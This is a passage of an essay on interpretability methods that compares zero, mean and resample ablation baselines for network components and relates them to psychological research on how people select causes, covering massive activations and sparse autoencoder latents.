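If 0 is excluded only because it never occurs, the exclusion is a judgement of statistical normality, and somebody still has to choose the prompts. It is weaker than a default, because a default supplies a value to replace the activation, whereas the exclusion leaves everything from 3 to 8 and doesn't favour the mean. It can also rule out the mean, as it would for the two matched heads that gave 4 or $-4$ but never their mean of 0. It never rules out values taken from other prompts in the sample.

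Checking one value at a time is not enough, however, because the matched heads' serious values can still combine into a state that no reference prompt produces. McDonald describes two lamps on one switch, wired so that only one can be on at a time. Given that wiring, a model has to represent the lamps with a single variable. Similarly, if we count only the states that the reference prompts produce as possible, the two heads would be one variable, and we couldn't ask what either did alone. They are two variables if we count every state that a researcher can set in code.

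Every ablation that changes anything puts the network in a state that breaks one of its equations, so researchers can't exclude all such states. They have to allow some states that never occur, and their reasons for allowing them can be unrelated to normality. Someone who plans to delete a head to make the network smaller should test an output of zero, even if the head rarely produces it, because deletion will produce zero. Someone who wants to know how the network handles ordinary text has less reason to test zero.

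Fischer's advice about disagreement also applies to ablation. If a researcher reports only that mean ablation of a head had no effect, readers can't tell whether zero ablation would also have had no effect or whether the researcher didn't consider it worth testing. It would be clearer to report the effects of several replacement values and say separately which of them matter for the question and why.

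## How people pick causes: experiments and sampling models

Blanchard and Schaffer call the effect of norms on causal judgement a bias, while Hitchcock and Knobe call it competent use of the concept of cause. Much of the evidence comes from Knobe and Fraser's pen story and later variations on it. In the original story, professors took pens as often as assistants did, so the professor's act was abnormal only because it broke a rule.

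Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, describe two variations of the pen story. When Phillips and colleagues changed the rule so that everyone was allowed to take pens, people were significantly less inclined to say that the professor caused the problem. Roxborough and Cumby kept the rule against professors taking pens, but in their version professors always took them and assistants never did. People still tended to name the professor rather than the assistant, so a rule can outweigh frequency, at least in this story.

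### When both factors are needed, and when either is enough

Both acts were necessary for the shortage in the pen story. In such cases, people rate a factor as more causal when it is abnormal, which Icard and colleagues call abnormal inflation. They predicted that people would rate an abnormal factor as less causal when either factor alone would have been enough, and called this abnormal deflation.

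To test this, they wrote stories about two people, Suzy and Billy. In one, Suzy and Billy walk into a room at the same time and set off a motion detector. Some participants read that the detector needs two people in the room, and others that one is enough. Suzy was always supposed to be there. Billy was supposed to be there in some versions and had no business there in others. Each participant read a single version and rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that Billy caused the detector to go off. Three other stories had the same design, with outcomes such as a bridge collapse and a car starting. A second experiment used new stories in which Billy's part was improbable instead of forbidden. The average ratings were as follows:

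| Kind of norm | What the outcome needed | Abnormal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule (426 people) | Both factors | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Rule | Either factor | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Frequency (370 people) | Both factors | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Frequency | Either factor | 3.89 | 4.67 |

The reversal appeared for both kinds of norm. It was smaller than the ordinary effect (for rules, 0.93 points against 2.24), but it is harder to explain. Halpern and Hitchcock's normality ordering doesn't predict it. The ordering ranks causes by how normal their witnesses are, and when either factor is enough, both have the same witness, the world in which neither is present, so neither factor ranks above the other.

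People's ratings of one factor also depend on how normal the other factor is. In a 2015 experiment by Kominsky and colleagues, Alex wins a game if a coin lands heads and two dice total more than a set number. Alex gets heads and rolls a 12. Participants gave the coin less credit when Alex needed more than 11 than when he needed more than 2. The difference disappeared when either the coin or the dice could win the game alone.

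These stories involve people or the games they play, so participants might have been thinking about blame or luck. Gerstenberg and Icard (2020), in *Expectations affect physical causation judgments*, therefore used animations of moving balls. Two balls roll towards a third, and each has a blocker that sometimes stops it. In one condition, both balls must hit the third to send it through a gate. In another, one is enough. After watching how often each blocker let its ball through, participants chose which of the two balls better explained what had happened. When both balls were needed, they overwhelmingly chose the one that was usually blocked. When one was enough, they chose the one that usually got through. So both effects occur even when there are no agents to blame.

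### A model built from necessity and sufficiency

Icard and colleagues explain these patterns by supposing that people imagine alternatives at random, and imagine normal alternatives more often. To judge whether $C$ caused $E$, a person imagines a value for $C$:

- If the imagined value is 0, so that $C$ is absent, the person keeps everything else as it was and checks whether $E$ disappears. This tests whether $C$ was necessary.
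- If the imagined value is 1, so that $C$ is present, the person lets the background vary and checks whether $E$ occurs. This tests whether $C$ is sufficient.

The causal strength of $C$ is the proportion of checks that succeed. Over many repetitions it approaches

$$\kappa(C, E) = P(C=0)\,N + P(C=1)\,S,$$

where $N$ is the necessity of $C$ and $S$ its sufficiency. $P$ is the chance that a person imagines a value. Icard and colleagues assume that this chance rises both with how frequent the value is and with how well it conforms to rules, though they don't say how the two combine.

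Suppose $C$, another factor $A$ and the outcome $E$ all occurred. If $E$ needed both factors, then $C$ was necessary, so $N = 1$. $C$ brings about $E$ only when $A$ is there too, so $S = P(A)$, and

$$\kappa(C, E) = 1 - P(C)\,\big(1 - P(A)\big).$$

The strength of $C$ falls as $C$ becomes more normal and rises as $A$ does, in line with the pen story and Alex's coin. If either factor was enough, $C$ was unnecessary but sufficient, so $N = 0$, $S = 1$ and

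$$\kappa(C, E) = P(C).$$

Now the strength of $C$ rises with its normality and does not depend on $A$ at all.

Judea Pearl had already proposed a measure that combines necessity and sufficiency. In these two cases it equals $P(A)$ and $1 - P(A)$, so it doesn't depend on the normality of $C$ and produces neither inflation nor deflation. Icard and colleagues get both effects by weighting the two parts differently. They chose the weights because the sampling procedure seemed natural for a human mind, and they deny that the measure is meant to capture what causal strength really is.

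### A model built from correlation

Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, drop the two separate tests. On their account, people imagine many ways the situation could have gone and judge $C$ a strong cause if $C$ and $E$ tend to go together across them. The measure, from Quillien (2020), is the average change in $E$ that an intervention on $C$ would produce, scaled by how much $C$ and $E$ vary. It equals the correlation between $C$ and $E$ when they have no common cause and $E$ does not influence $C$.

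Quillien and Lucas also assume that people stay close to what happened. For each factor, a person copies the actual value with probability $s$, and otherwise draws a value according to its ordinary probability. The chance of imagining the value $x$ is then

$$q(x) = s\,\delta(x) + (1 - s)\,P(x),$$

where $\delta(x)$ is 1 if $x$ is the actual value and 0 if not.

Write $q_C$ and $q_A$ for the chances of imagining that $C$ and $A$ are present. If $E$ needs both, it occurs in a proportion $q_C q_A$ of the imagined situations, and its covariance with $C$ is $q_C q_A(1 - q_C)$. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

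$$r(C, E) = \sqrt{\frac{q_A\,(1 - q_C)}{1 - q_C\,q_A}}.$$

In an example game, a player draws one ball from each of two boxes. In the first box, one ball in ten is green, and in the second, nine in ten are blue. The player needs both a green ball and a blue ball to win, and draws both. The first model gives the green ball a strength of $1 - 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.99$ and the blue ball $1 - 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.19$. If we set $s = 0$, so that people imagine each combination of balls as often as it would really occur, the second model gives $\sqrt{0.81/0.91} \approx 0.94$ for the green ball and $\sqrt{0.01/0.91} \approx 0.10$ for the blue. The table also includes the version in which either ball is enough to win.

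| To win, the player needs | Green, $\kappa$ | Blue, $\kappa$ | Green, $r$ | Blue, $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both balls | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Either ball | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.94 |

The models agree closely here, which is why experiments with two factors can hardly distinguish them. The value of $s$ that best fits Quillien and Lucas's own experiments is 0.73, which changes the correlations in the first row to about 0.95 and 0.28, so the green ball still scores much higher.

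The two models do differ when a factor is always present. If every ball in the second box were blue, drawing a blue ball could not correlate with winning, because it would never vary. In the correlation-based model, its strength therefore falls to zero as its probability approaches 1. The first model would still give it a strength of 0.1, the probability of drawing green. A 1991 experiment by Cheng and Novick seems to support the value of zero, because people did not call a factor a cause if it was present in every case.

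### Urns, and a flipper the ball never reached

Quillien and Lucas designed games for which the models disagree. In the first game, a player draws one ball from each of four urns and needs three coloured balls to win. In two of the urns, one ball in ten is coloured, and in the other two, nine in ten are. The player draws a coloured ball from all four. No single draw was necessary, so the first model reduces to the sufficiency term and favours the likely draws. The correlation model favours the unlikely draws, because in most imagined rounds both likely draws succeed and winning depends on the unlikely ones. In a small sample of 37 participants, the ratings agreed with the correlation model, at 6.45 out of 9 for the unlikely draws and 5.35 for the likely ones.

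A larger experiment used three urns with a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of giving a coloured ball, and the player needed at least two coloured balls to win. In about nine rounds out of ten, exactly one of the two extreme urns gives a coloured ball, so the outcome depends on the middle urn. After watching a player draw coloured balls from all three urns, participants rated the middle draw highest, at 6.52, against 5.52 for the unlikely draw and 5.12 for the likely one, which suggests that people do not simply prefer the rarest or the most common event.

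Other participants saw the same game, except that the player missed with the 95% urn and won with the other two. They rated the unlikely draw above the middle one, 7.65 to 6.36. The odds and the ten practice rounds were the same in both versions. Only this player's results differed, which supports the assumption that people imagine alternatives close to the actual case.

In the last experiment, a ball drops onto the top flipper, which sends it right to a second flipper that tips it into a winning bucket. A third flipper stands on the left, where the ball never goes. Participants rated the top flipper 7.11 as a cause when the left flipper pointed away from its bucket and 4.95 when it pointed towards it, since in the second case the ball would have won either way. Both models can explain this difference. The ratings also rose from 5.91 to 6.10 if the left flipper *usually* pointed away. Only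 the correlation model predicted this rise, but it is tiny.

In a game with two colours of ball, however, the necessity–sufficiency model predicted the average ratings better than the correlation model did, with a correlation of 0.98 compared with 0.80. Icard and colleagues also left the exact definitions of necessity and sufficiency open, so different definitions might fix some of their model's failures.

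James Woodward offers a simpler explanation of the three-urn results in *What Explains Causal Selection* (2026). People could first find the most likely combination of draws that explains the win, then pick the less likely draw in it. When all three draws succeed, that combination is the draws from the middle and likely urns, so people would pick the middle one. When the draw from the likely urn fails, only the other two draws remain, so people would pick the unlikely one. The same rule would pick the unlikely draws in the four-urn game, so these results are weaker evidence for correlation than they first appear.

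*Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) compared models using a realistic situation in which causes only sometimes have their effects and some causes act through others. Participants judged both what would have happened otherwise and which factor was responsible. A new model, the Exogenous Sampler, did as well as the leading ones, though all the models had shortcomings. It also specifies the mental steps involved, which Quillien and Lucas do not specify.

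The models so far score one event at a time. *Plural causes* presents evidence that people can select several events together as the main cause. This fits Buckwalter's finding that, given the option, nearly everyone blamed some deleted emails on two people both being logged on. A model that ranks only single events can't produce this answer, however well it predicts the ratings.

### Part of the concept, or a bias

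People may rate rule-breakers as more causal because they want to blame them, which would mean that norms distort causal judgement from outside. Abnormal deflation is hard to explain on this view. Billy is just as much at fault for entering the room when the detector needs only one person, yet participants then rated him as less of a cause than if he had been allowed in, whereas a wish to blame him should have raised the rating.

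Icard and colleagues don't entirely rule out that a wish to blame affects causal judgments. Inflation was weaker in their story about starting a car, the only one with a good outcome, and they suggest that people may be reluctant to credit a wrongdoer with something good. Kirfel and Lagnado, in *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition*, point out that experimenters also often neglect the influence of what the people in a story know. Quillien and Lucas report that people give a higher causal rating to an agent who knew what an action would lead to, so an experiment on frequency has to keep the agents' knowledge constant.

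Henne, O'Neill and colleagues (2021), in *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*, studied judgments about outcomes that had not happened yet. They showed 275 people videos in which two balls collide and one of them heads for a goal, past a paddle that may block its way. Before each video they announced a norm, such as that the balls were not supposed to collide or that the paddle was supposed to block the tube. The video stopped before the ball reached the goal, and participants chose what *will* cause it to get there. When a factor violated the norm, the odds of choosing it were about 3 to 14 times higher, depending on the video. In a later experiment, making the objects seem more like agents did not change the effect.

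It is hard to see how blame could distort people's causal judgments when the outcome hasn't happened yet and there is nobody to blame. Henne and colleagues allow that a blame theory might be extended to cover anticipated blame. But an explanation based on imagined alternatives already covers past and future events, whether they involve people or balls, so it seems better.

A sampling model doesn't show that norms are part of the concept of cause. It describes how people pick causes but doesn't establish whether their picks are correct, so Blanchard and Schaffer could accept such a model and still call the results biased. Sytsma, Livengood and Rose hold a third view, that when ordinary people call something a cause, they are partly attributing responsibility. On that view, norms matter because of what "cause" ordinarily means.

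The third view is a problem for theories with defaults. *Following the FAD* argues that Hitchcock's theory and Halpern and Hitchcock's are both supposed to match what untrained people say about particular cases, and presents evidence that they don't for several variations on one simple story. It then uses the responsibility view to repair them. If the repair is right, these theories may need "normal" to mean something closer to "what someone was responsible for" than to "what usually happens", which would make them hard to apply to attention heads.

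### What selection is for

Woodward thinks the dispute rests on the mistaken assumption that people have a single concept of cause, which either includes norms or does not. On Woodward's view, there are many kinds of causal judgement, each answering a different question about the same structure, and selection is only one of them. We can ask about the total effect of one variable on another, its effect along a particular route, or what caused a particular event. Our interests determine which question we ask, but the answer can still be objective.

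Some of these judgements appear to ignore normality. When Suzy's rock breaks the bottle just before Billy's arrives, Suzy's throw is the cause, however often she throws rocks and whether or not she is allowed to. Woodward cites unpublished experiments by Patricia Cheng and colleagues with simulated collisions, in which base rates did not affect judgements of such cases. Participants gave the top rating to the object that arrived first and zero to the other. Ratings in selection experiments usually fall in between, because every candidate contributed.

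Woodward's other example is a poison that kills most people who take it. The number of people who take it doesn't affect how deadly it is or whether it killed a particular person. We have good reason to want judgements like this, because they still hold where the poison is more common.

Psychologists disagree about whether selecting a cause is separate from identifying which factors had any influence. Morris and colleagues, whom Woodward quotes, propose a single process that gives every factor a graded score: zero for the colour of a camper's shirt, a small score for oxygen and a large one for the match. Quillien and Lucas are closer to Woodward and treat selection as a further task, which begins once people know which factors had any influence. The cases with rocks seem to favour separating the two tasks, although the main experiments on them are not yet published.

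If selection is a separate kind of judgement, we can ask what it is good for. Woodward compares three main answers.

One explanation for causal selection is that it picks out the best target for an intervention. Suppose a fire needs a lit match and dry leaves, and leaves are nearly always present. Starting another fire then usually requires only a match, while removing either the match or the leaves would prevent one, so the match is at least as good a target as the leaves in both cases. If either of two diseases would be fatal, the common one is the better one to prevent. People select these same factors as causes.

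Another view is that a good cause should be both necessary and sufficient, as in Icard and colleagues' formula. Woodward is impressed by how well the formula fits the data, but he asks why its particular weights should be rational, given that Pearl's measure also combines necessity with sufficiency and fits less well.

The third answer, which Woodward credits to Cheng, is attribution. If a patient has symptoms that either of two diseases would produce, and we don't know which is present, the more common disease is the better guess. People may reason this way even when they know that both causes are present. For the fire, they would have to ask instead what usually explains the *absence* of a fire. The usual explanation is that nobody lit a match, so they select the match.

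All three accounts have trouble explaining one result from the experiment with the balls. When the gate needed both balls and the blockers stopped both, either blocking was enough to keep the third ball out. The accounts predict that people would then select the blocking that happens more often, but people chose each about half the time. Woodward notes that the intervention account can explain this if we assume that participants wanted to reproduce the outcome, since blocking either ball would do that. But to explain the case of the two diseases, we had to assume that people wanted to prevent the outcome. Unless we can identify people's goal independently of the result, the account can fit almost any pattern.

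In Woodward's most useful example, the purposes conflict. A malnourished patient dies of an infection, but any of a dozen other infections would also have been fatal. If malnutrition is common and this infection is rare, the necessity–sufficiency formula selects the infection, as a coroner probably would. Yet anyone who wants to prevent such deaths should treat the malnutrition, because the patient would soon have caught another infection. Woodward knows of no experiment on cases like this, but argues that malnutrition is the better choice even if most people would not choose it. If he is right, the purpose of selection can be a reason to correct people's judgements, and agreement with those judgements is not enough to justify a method.

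### Sampling alternatives for a network

Resample ablation also draws alternatives from a distribution, and in one kind of case it ranks factors as people do. Suppose a network gives the right answer only if two heads are both on, and on this prompt they are. The first head is on for 10% of the reference prompts and the second for 90%. Resampling the first head turns it off and loses the answer in 90% of draws, while resampling the second does so in only 10%. These figures are the $1 - P(C)$ in Icard and colleagues' formula, which is the necessity part; resampling leaves out the sufficiency part.

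Mean ablation gives the same ranking. If the network computes the smaller of the two heads' values, with 1 for on and 0 for off, its output is 1 when both heads are on. Setting the first head to its mean of 0.1 then lowers the output by 0.9, and setting the second to its mean of 0.9 lowers it by 0.1. Zero ablation of either head lowers the output by 1, which fits the egalitarian view that both are equally causes.

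The resemblance ends when either head alone is enough to produce the answer. Replacing one head then never changes the answer, whatever the baseline, so both heads score zero. People would still prefer the head that is usually on as the cause. To match their judgments, a researcher would have to add the sufficiency test or vary the other head as well.

But there is no reason to imitate them. The sampling models are hypotheses about how people rate causes, so they are wrong if people's ratings don't match their predictions. The 90% for the first head is a fact about the network and the chosen prompts, and it would still be true if everyone thought the second head was the real cause.

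Woodward's poison example suggests that a typical value would be the wrong baseline when a researcher wants a result that carries over to other kinds of text. If the first head were on for half of the reference prompts instead of a tenth, resampling it would lose the answer in only 50% of draws, even though the network had not changed. The researcher therefore has a reason to state the effect of switching the head from on to off, and to report separately how often it is on.

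## The argument that the mean activation is a component's normal state

Researchers who use mean ablation seldom mention normality, and philosophers who write about normality don't write about ablation. But it is easy to build an argument that connects them:

1. To explain what a network did on some input, we should say what differed from the normal case.
2. A component is in its normal state when it has its typical activation.
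3. A component's mean activation represents its typical activation.
4. So when we ablate a component, we should replace its activation with the mean.

Treating the mean activation as a component's normal state has much in its favor. Someone who asks why GPT-2 answered "John" on one prompt usually takes for granted that the network can handle English, much as someone who asks why a train crashed takes its ordinary weight for granted. An attention head has no resting state, and we don't know its function in advance, but we can record its activations on a thousand ordinary prompts. If we must summarize them with a single value, the mean is the obvious choice because it has the smallest average squared distance to them.

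There is also evidence against each step. Some language models can't predict text without certain activations that hardly vary, so an account of differences alone would leave out something essential. What is typical depends on the prompts, since a component that is always active on Python code may be inactive on poetry. The mean may also be unlike any value the component produces, as with the two matched heads that gave 4 or −4 but never 0. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting units in image-recognition networks to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their means, which would be surprising if the mean were the more ordinary value. Someone who accepts all three premises may still doubt the conclusion, since Li and Janson found constants that harm GPT-2 much less than the mean does.

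### What the mean removes

The argument is at its strongest when later steps read the component linearly. Suppose a later quantity, such as a logit, is

$$y = wa + b,$$

where $a$ is the component's activation, $w$ is a fixed weight, and $b$ is everything else. Over the reference inputs, $a$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If we replace $a$ with a constant $c$, then $y$ changes by $w(c - a)$, and the average squared change is

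$$w^2\,\mathbb{E}[(a - c)^2] = w^2\sigma^2 + w^2(\mu - c)^2.$$

To see why, write $a - c$ as $(a - \mu) + (\mu - c)$ and square it. The cross term disappears because $a - \mu$ averages to zero. The three total ablations then give

$$\text{mean: } w^2\sigma^2, \qquad \text{zero: } w^2\sigma^2 + w^2\mu^2, \qquad \text{resample: } 2w^2\sigma^2.$$

Resampling doubles the variance term because the replacement varies as much as the original does.

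If a head gives 4 on half of the prompts and 6 on the other half, with $w = 1$, its mean is 5 and its variance is 1. The average squared effect is then 1 under mean ablation, 2 under resampling and 26 under zero ablation. The effect is 25 larger under zero ablation than under mean ablation because zero ablation also removes the head's mean contribution of 5. Mean ablation leaves that 5 in place on every prompt and so treats it as background. A head that gave 1 and −1 equally often would score 1 under both zero and mean ablation, because its mean is 0.

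The argument about normality is more exact in a linear setting, where a component's effect splits into a part that varies and a part that does not. Mean ablation measures the part that varies. Li and Janson note that the mean is also the best constant in this setting if we judge the ablated network by the squared distance between its output and the original network's output. They allow the weight to vary from input to input, as long as it is independent of the component's activation.

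Squaring the changes in $y$ matters, however, because the plain changes average to exactly zero for every component with a linear readout when they are taken over the same inputs used to compute the mean. The increases and decreases cancel, so a head could determine the answer on every prompt and still score zero.

Most of a network is nonlinear, and Li and Janson point out that the mean can then be an arbitrarily poor substitute for the component's activation.

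### A component that is always high enough

Suppose a component's output always lies between 4 and 6 on the reference prompts, and the next step works only if it receives at least 3. If we set the component to zero, the next step fails on every prompt, and we conclude that the component is essential. If we set it to its mean, which must also lie between 4 and 6, nothing changes, and we conclude that it doesn't matter. Resampling and matched prompts also show no effect, because they supply values in the same range. Setting the component to 2 would do as much damage as setting it to zero, so zero has no special status here.

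On these prompts, the zero result shows that the next step needs a large enough number from this component, and the mean result shows that a constant can supply it, so the next step doesn't need anything the component computes about the particular prompt. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) explain that zero ablation deletes the component, whereas mean ablation replaces it with a bias term, a fixed vector added to the residual stream.

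*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports something similar in real language models, where a handful of entries in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, a median entry has a magnitude of about 0.2, while the largest has a mean of about 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141 across 100 text samples. If later layers depend linearly on the largest entry, zero ablation would have about 330 times the average squared effect of mean ablation.

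The actual difference was even larger. Sun and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model seems to be choosing between, so lower is better. Setting at most four of these entries to zero in a single layer raised perplexity from 5.47 to infinity and cut average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their means left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94%.

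Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on many more models. These are some of their perplexities on text from Wikipedia:

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
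| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

Mean ablation gives the same result in every row, so it can't distinguish Llama-3.2-3B, which fails without these activations, from Gemma-3-12B, which works almost as well without them. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict how a model will respond, so a researcher has to test it with another baseline.

When massive activations are set to zero, performance might collapse partly because the change is so large, and not only because the model loses a useful constant. As a control, Sun and colleagues zeroed the same number of median-sized activations and saw no loss of performance. But this changed each by only about 0.2, whereas zeroing the largest massive activation changed it by more than 2,500. A training experiment gives better evidence that the model uses massive activations as constants. When Sun and colleagues trained a model with explicit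 bias terms in its attention layers, it no longer developed massive activations. They tried this only on GPT-2, and Owen and colleagues report that adding bias terms doesn't prevent them in every model.

### Oxygen in a Python prompt

The closest counterpart to oxygen comes from work on dictionary latents. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, Caples, Nainani and colleagues (2025) placed four sparse autoencoders about ten layers apart in the model's residual stream. They searched for the smallest set of latents that preserved the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers, replacing each remaining latent with its mean at the same token position.

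One of their tasks was to predict the output of a short Python session. The session defines a dictionary of people's ages, then looks up a name. If the name is in the dictionary, the next token is the start of an age. If not, it is "Traceback", the first word of a Python error message.

To give either answer sensibly, the model has to represent that the prompt is Python. But every prompt in the task is Python, so the latents that represent this stay close to their means. Replacing them with their means therefore changes little, and the search can leave them out of the circuit. In reply to a reader, Caples and colleagues gave this as their reason for using mean ablation. Zero ablation would have forced every latent the task needs into the circuit, including many that they "don't really care about".

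People treat oxygen the same way when a match starts a fire. The model needs the "is Python" latents for both answers, so they can't explain why it gives one rather than the other. As with oxygen in the laboratory, different surroundings would change the result. If half of the reference prompts were ordinary prose, the latents would vary and their means would no longer match their values on Python prompts, so the search would be more likely to keep them.

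By leaving out the background, Caples and colleagues got an explanation made only of differences, and it predicted a mistake on a new kind of prompt. Among the remaining latents, they found some that respond to repeated tokens. The model seemed to check whether the name in the lookup had appeared before, but not whether it had appeared as a key. They therefore wrote a dictionary with ages as keys and names as values, and looked up one of the names. Python would report an error, but the model gave a 66% probability to "1", the start of an age, and 8% to "Traceback".

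However, that prompt was still Python, and the circuit gives no reason to expect any particular behavior outside Python. Whether the latents count as background also depends on whether the prompts are built from a template. The method needs a template so that each token position has a fixed role and a meaningful mean. For tasks without one, Caples and colleagues say they would have to use zero ablation. The "is Python" latents would then return to the circuit, even though the model had not changed.

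### Why researchers choose the mean

Researchers' reasons are mostly less philosophical. In 2022, *Interpretability in the Wild* rejected zero as arbitrary and suggested that later components might rely on the average activation of earlier ones as an implicit bias term. Mean ablation keeps that bias. For example, if a head always outputs some name, its average activation preserves the information that the output is a name, but not which name.

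García-Carrasco and colleagues compared mean and zero ablation while cutting GPT-2 small down to the parts it needs for a single task, such as completing "The Chief Executive Officer (" with "CEO". With mean ablation, they removed a third of the parameters (not counting the embeddings) and all but two of the attention heads, and the model still got every test example right. With zero ablation, they could remove at most about 20% before accuracy dropped sharply. They think zero ablation is more likely to push later components into unusual states, which makes the removed component look more important than it is.

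Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call mean ablation only "slightly more principled" than zero ablation, arguing that zero has no special meaning. They usually prefer to take the replacement from a matched prompt, but point out that this can also miss relevant components. For example, swapping activations between a prompt about the country Angela Merkel leads and one about the country Joe Biden leads can find components that track the person, but not those that determine that the answer should be a country, because both prompts call for a country.

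Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, prefer mean ablation for this reason. They trained small models on Python code with most of the weights fixed at zero, and tested each circuit by freezing everything outside it at its average over the training data. In one task, the model has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string. The matched prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations between them would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name. Mean ablation catches that part because the name varies across the training data. In early experiments, swapping made it easier to get good scores, but the circuits were unsatisfying.

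So mean ablation and matched prompts both miss whatever stays fixed across the inputs being compared, though a wider range of inputs leaves less fixed. But even averaging over all of Gao and colleagues' training data can't reveal how a model recognises Python, because their models were trained only on Python.

The developers of causal scrubbing, a stricter test in which a supposedly irrelevant component may take any value it has on the training data, object that mean ablation can put a network into an unfamiliar state, change performance unpredictably, and remove variation the network needs. Gao and colleagues reply that an unfamiliar state matters only if the circuit depends on the ablated parts, and that it should then hurt performance much more often than it helps. The errors would therefore tend to make a circuit look worse than it is. To guard against removing needed variation, they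 also ablate the circuit itself and check that performance collapses.

This defence is reasonable where activations vary, but it doesn't cover constant components. Under mean ablation, every component outside the circuit still contributes its average. The circuit can rely on these contributions, so it may look more self-sufficient than it is. The reverse check doesn't help, because mean-ablating a constant component has no effect, whether it is inside or outside the circuit.

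### When the missing component matters

The main cost of mean ablation, then, is that a component that always does the same necessary work disappears from the explanation. García-Carrasco and colleagues seem to have seen this happen. On average, their reduced models kept only 20% to 57% of the heads that earlier researchers had identified by hand as important for the same tasks. One reason they suggest is that the mean output of some of those heads is good enough. (They also think that some of the heads contributed very little, and that earlier researchers used other kinds of ablation.)

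This is not a problem for their purpose, because they want a smaller model and replacing a head with a bias term makes it smaller. It is also not a problem for explaining why the model wrote "Traceback" rather than an age. But it leaves out part of the explanation of how the original network does the task.

How much they have lost depends on why the component was constant. The massive activations stay nearly the same whatever the text, so their average values describe their contribution almost completely, and it is enough to list them as constants next to the circuit. The "is Python" latents are constant only because of the prompts. The model had to recognise the language to produce that steady value, and a bias term with the same value would be wrong if the text were a recipe. Here mean ablation hides a computation, and listing the average would not reveal it.

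A researcher can tell these cases apart by fixing the component at a constant on a much wider range of inputs. Gao and colleagues did this for a circuit that closes a Python string with the matching quotation mark. An attention head in the circuit looks back for the opening quotation mark, using a query that seemed to be the same every time. Fixing the query at a constant across all of the training data raised the model's loss by only 0.000026 nats per token (the nat is a unit of prediction error). Setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147, more than five times as much. The small increase in the first case suggests that a constant describes the query fairly well, and the larger increase in the second suggests that the model depends on its value. Gao and colleagues therefore keep the query in their account of the circuit and describe it as constant.

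A circuit found with mean ablation can still include components that the network uses for all its tasks. Li and Subramani found 17 components that belonged to the circuits for all six of their tasks in Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of them MLP blocks that probably do general-purpose work. Across their five models, circuits made largely of such shared components were on average slightly more necessary under mean ablation than under zero ablation. A component can serve every task and still give a different output for every prompt, in which case it ranks as important under mean ablation. So a researcher who uses the mean to exclude general-purpose components will remove the "is Python" latents but keep much of what the model would use for any text.

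## Zero as the default state of sparse dictionary latents

If zero is the natural default for any part of a network, it should be for sparse dictionary latents, because researchers train them to be off most of the time. An attention head has no off state, which is much of why it is hard to choose between zero and the mean as its ablation baseline.

### How a latent gets its value

A latent belongs to a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. It takes an activation vector $x$, such as the residual stream at one token, and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, write its two steps as

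$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder first gives each latent a score, and the function $\sigma$ sets low scores to exactly zero. Some autoencoders learn a threshold for each latent and zero everything below it. Others, as in *Beyond Task Success* (2026), use a top-k rule that keeps the $k$ largest scores and zeroes the rest. The decoder then multiplies each latent's value by that latent's direction, adds up the results, and adds a fixed vector, the decoder bias.

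The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is never perfect. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, therefore write the original activation as

$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \epsilon(x),$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, $b$ is the decoder bias and $\epsilon(x)$ is the reconstruction error. In their dictionaries for a small language model, the error accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in $x$.

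To ablate a latent, researchers usually set it to zero and keep everything else. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), this means encoding the activation, zeroing the chosen latents, decoding, and adding the original error back. Every other term stays the same, so the result is simply

$$x - f_i v_i,$$

which is how *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) computes it. Setting the latent to its mean $\mu_i$ instead gives $x + (\mu_i - f_i)v_i$.

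### The case for zero

If a default is the absence of an event, zero is a strong candidate for a latent's default, because a latent at zero has detected nothing and adds nothing to the reconstruction. Zero is also the most common value. If a dictionary has 16,384 latents and a top-k rule keeps 100 of them at each token, the average latent is zero on about 99.4% of tokens.

The mean looks like a much worse default than zero. A latent that is on for 1% of tokens, always at strength 8, has a mean of 0.08. If its threshold is higher than that, it can never take this value. On the tokens where it fires, the two ablations are almost the same, since zero ablation lowers it by 8 and mean ablation by 7.92. On the remaining 99%, zero ablation does nothing, while mean ablation turns the latent slightly on.

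For one latent with a linear readout of weight $w$, the choice between zero and mean ablation hardly matters, since the average squared effect is $0.64w^2$ under zero ablation and $0.6336w^2$ under mean ablation. It matters more when a researcher tests a circuit by ablating everything outside it, because mean ablation then turns on thousands of latents weakly at a token where only a hundred or so would normally be active. The resulting vector may still be ordinary, though. With every latent set to its mean, the decoder returns $b + \sum_i \mu_i v_i$, which is exactly the average reconstruction.

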